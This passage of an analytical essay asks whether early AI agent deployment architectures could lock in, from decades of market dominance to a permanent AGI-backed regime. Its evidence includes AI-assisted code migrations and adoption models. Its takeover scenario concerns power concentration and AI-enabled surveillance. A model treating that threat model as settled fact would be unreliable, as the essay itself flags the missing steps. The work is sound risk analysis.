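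The argument requires a government's risk of collapse to fall from one period of security to the next, even if the periods keep getting longer. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly collapse eventually. If the risk halves with every period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, such as better forecasting and fewer rivals, but no government has ever shown that it can keep reducing the risk indefinitely.

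### From shopping agents to a permanent order

Neither text explains how a choice about today's agents would lead to anything like this. The path would need at least seven steps:

| Step | Do the two texts supply it? |
|---|---|
| 1. A few companies' fleets remain the main source of people's agents for decades | No |
| 2. Governments, police and armies adopt the same arrangement | No |
| 3. This gives somebody power that another arrangement would have denied them | No |
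| 4. AGI arrives, and its makers can reliably choose its goals | They assume AGI and argue that reliable goals are achievable |
| 5. Whoever has the power tries to make it last | Yes, mostly from historical examples |
| 6. They defeat their rivals or make a binding deal with them | Partly; MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely |
| 7. They turn a hold of some years into a permanent one | Yes, if the risk of losing power keeps falling |

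The steps that involve deployment architecture are missing. There is some evidence that fleets could stay dominant for decades, but much less that armies would copy them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests they would not, because it gave governments a reason to run their own agents, whatever the public uses.

The early choice also might not make a difference. A government with AGI could build a permanent institution from scratch, even in a country where everyone owned their agents. Widespread ownership might make it harder to seize power, but it would offer little protection afterwards, because Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to have far more AI systems than everyone else combined.

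An early agent architecture could therefore contribute to a permanent outcome, but neither text gives much reason to expect it to determine one. Its possible effects over the next few decades are the main reason to care about it.

### The argument that AI makes old choices cheap to undo

Even a few decades may be too long if AI makes it easy to replace old systems. The argument has three premises:

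1. People keep an old arrangement mainly because converting to a new one takes too much work.
2. AI can do most of that work, and people can check the result.
3. AI does it for a small fraction of the old cost in time and money.

If all three are true, lock-in should weaken as AI improves.

The second premise has good support. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) points out that people stay with a bank or payroll system largely because leaving is a hassle. Somebody has to move the records, redirect the payments and notify everyone. An agent could do all of this, and the customer could easily check whether the payments went through.

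*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that AI can translate between almost any two data formats and use a website as a person would, so a company gains little by refusing to offer a way for software to connect. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

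Two large rewrites in 2026 support the third premise. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a programming language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he moved it in 11 days to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. He used up to 64 copies of Claude at once, some to translate the code and others to look for mistakes in it. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features.

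Bun had been locked in to Zig in the ordinary economic sense. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative to a rewrite was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever, and that choosing a language was "a one-way decision" until very recently. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, and the team has fixed them all. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so it benefits from this account, but other companies also run the new version.

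GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work cost about $120,000 in AI use and took three weeks of his time. The engineer, Toub, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. GitHub replaced one part at a time and, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), kept releasing new versions throughout.

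The savings aren't always so large. *SDAD* (2026) describes a twelve-month study at Google in which AI roughly halved the effort needed for 39 smaller migrations. Still, a migration that would once have taken a team a year now takes weeks.

Makers of coding agents are already converting data from rival products to win customers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found companies writing importers for users' stored sessions from rival agents. One agent, OpenCode, can read skills written for Claude Code. Importers make it easier to leave, but their existence also suggests that these companies think stored history keeps people from leaving.

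### What a rewrite leaves in place

Bun's conversion was easy largely because it changed nothing for anybody outside the team. Users didn't have to do anything because the new program behaved like the old one. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" when Anthropic put it into Claude Code.

Changing a deployment architecture is different because it changes who holds the permissions and whose instructions prevail. If a household moves from a company's fleet to its own agent, its bank has to accept the new agent, and the bank's own staffing, rules and priorities can delay that. Similar delays occur even within one company. At Bloomberg, the financial data firm, an AI system proposed changes to old code much faster than the teams that owned it could absorb them, according to *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026).

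Bun also had an unusually good way to check the result, with over a million automatic tests that worked in any programming language. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that after an old system's code is translated, experts still have to confirm that the new system does the same job. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss an old program's hidden behaviour. Most households, by contrast, have fewer than ten tests of whether a new agent understands them as well as the old one did.

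People sometimes stay with a system even when it is easy to copy. Anyone can copy Bitcoin's software and its public record of transactions, and many people have started rival versions. As Catalini and colleagues point out, these have all stayed economically marginal because people value the version they expect everyone else to treat as the real one. AI can't copy that expectation along with the software. The same would be true of an agent ID system that banks and shops trust.

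Laws don't change just because conversion gets easier, either. Marro and Torr acknowledge that many websites' terms prohibit automated access, and that some sites take measures against it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, can send suspected AI visitors through a maze of meaningless pages. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a draft bill on agents' access to online services that US senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. Agents could speed up the drafting of such a bill, but Congress would still have to pass it.

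Those who profit from the current arrangement also have a reason to keep it. Zhang and Xu note that a complete ban on agents may protect a platform from new software coming between it and its customers. Such a platform won't open up just because connecting has become cheap. It may become more determined to keep agents out once high costs no longer do so.

Finally, converting with AI depends on whoever controls the AI. When Gergely interviewed Sumner for *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the model used for the rewrite was unavailable because of US export controls. Marro and Torr warn that lock-in could move to the companies that supply the agents. For example, a household that uses one company's agent to leave all the others still depends on that company.

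The first premise is therefore the weak one. Bun stayed in Zig mostly because switching would have taken so much work, and that is also a large part of why firms stay with one agent provider. The work of switching matters much less in keeping an ownership pattern in place. Cheap conversion should therefore weaken lock-in that would have lasted years, but have less effect on lock-in that lasts decades. Over the longest span it could even strengthen lock-in, because the same cheap labour that helps people leave an institution would help the institution watch them. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to be able to afford as much surveillance as it needs.

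### Early choices as imprints

An early choice can also outlast the original arrangement. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that have lasting effects on later models and how people deploy them. His examples include training data, the rules for whose instructions an AI should follow, and the decision to publish a model or keep it behind a company's service. If OpenAI's approval step for sensitive actions became the norm, it might survive in agents that people run at home in 2050, long after dots had disappeared.

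Jedlička argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence to AI wrongly treat society as passive. In practice people organise, as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The European Union, China and the United States also already regulate AI in different ways, so one arrangement may never take hold everywhere. He expects paths to branch and sometimes reverse, even though early choices have lasting effects.

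This is a useful correction to simple accounts of lock-in, but he does not measure how long an imprint lasts. He also writes that Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the country's dispute over railway gauges, yet the Great Western kept its own gauge for another 46 years.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests how an early arrangement might become more entrenched. Companies increasingly use AI to write software, and their tools, tests and staff skills adapt to particular models and agents. They then use that same setup to build the next generation of software. The paper argues that alternatives are easiest to promote while standards are still unsettled.

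### Does each new generation of models reset the market?

AI companies replace their best models every few months. Each replacement could give customers a fresh choice, so that no early lead survives. But the fast pace could also speed up lock-in, which took twenty years in the typewriter industry and might take only two years for agents.

Arthur's model can't settle how long an early arrangement would last, but it helps show that the answer depends on what carries over from one generation of agents to the next. In his town with two charging agents, if the market locked in after 441 adoptions, the average, the leading agent would be 580 households ahead by the 1,000th adoption. If new models then arrived and a new group of households started choosing, with nothing carried over from the old generation, the two agents would be level again.

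But suppose each old user still adds 4% of the benefit they used to, perhaps because the company learned something from serving them or because shops already accept its agents. The old lead is then worth 2.3, more than the natural preference of 2, so the market is locked in from the start of the new generation. If the new models had arrived after only 500 adoptions, the lead would have been 80, and lock-in would have required more than 25% of the benefit to carry over.

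Lock-in depends on how many people adopt an agent before the next generation arrives and how much of the previous generation's advantage survives the change, not on speed alone. If people adopt agents ten times faster and new models also arrive ten times faster, each generation has as many adoptions as before, and lock-in comes in a tenth of the time.

When a better model replaces an older one, the older model loses nearly all of its advantage, but an operator can keep almost all of its stored memories, permissions and agreements with shops. Fast progress should therefore keep changing which models lead, and to some extent which companies do, while leaving the underlying architecture largely unchanged. In the web traffic figures, ChatGPT lost share while the combined share of the three largest companies grew, which fits this pattern but would also fit several other explanations.

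Fast adoption could also bring lock-in sooner by making people worse at judging the alternatives. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models this by adapting Arthur's payoff. In the model, a person's payoff is the quality of the results divided by the effort required, plus a benefit from doing what others do. Quality falls as more people delegate, because mistakes spread and people lose the skill to notice them.

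Suppose quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 with each user, effort stays at 1, and each user adds 0.1 to the benefit of joining. With 100 users, quality has halved to 5, but the payoff has risen from 10 to 15, so people would keep joining as quality fell. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model doesn't show how fast people lose such skills.

Powerful people may also react to rapid change by trying to stop it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could cause so many upheavals within a single lifetime that leaders would need much more stable institutions just to stay in power and survive. In that case, the disruption caused by fast progress would bring lock-in sooner.

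### What would tell the two apart

The best time to test for lock-in is when a rival releases a clearly better model. If each generation resets the market, customers with years of stored memory should switch about as readily as those with almost none. If progress is bringing lock-in sooner, the gap between the two groups' switching rates should grow with each generation. Suppose 30% of recent customers and 25% of long-standing ones leave after one release, but 30% and 5% leave after a release two generations later. That would be strong evidence of growing lock-in, provided that the rivals' improvements were similar.

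Long-standing customers might also stay because they like the product. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare similar customers who joined just before and just after a company switched memory on by default. Agent companies have the data to do this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Researchers could test for lock-in by counting how many people start running their own agents after someone publishes a model that is easy to install and as good as the hosted ones. If hardly anyone does, something other than quality is holding the arrangement in place. Counting how many users switch from one company's fleet to another's would be a weaker test, because it would reveal little about architecture.

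Nobody can test the longest span this way, because the result would come too late to act on. But people can watch for the steps it would still require. It would be a warning sign if a government handed its policing to the same fleet that runs its citizens' agents, or if officials gave an AI system the power to enforce rules that no person could later amend.
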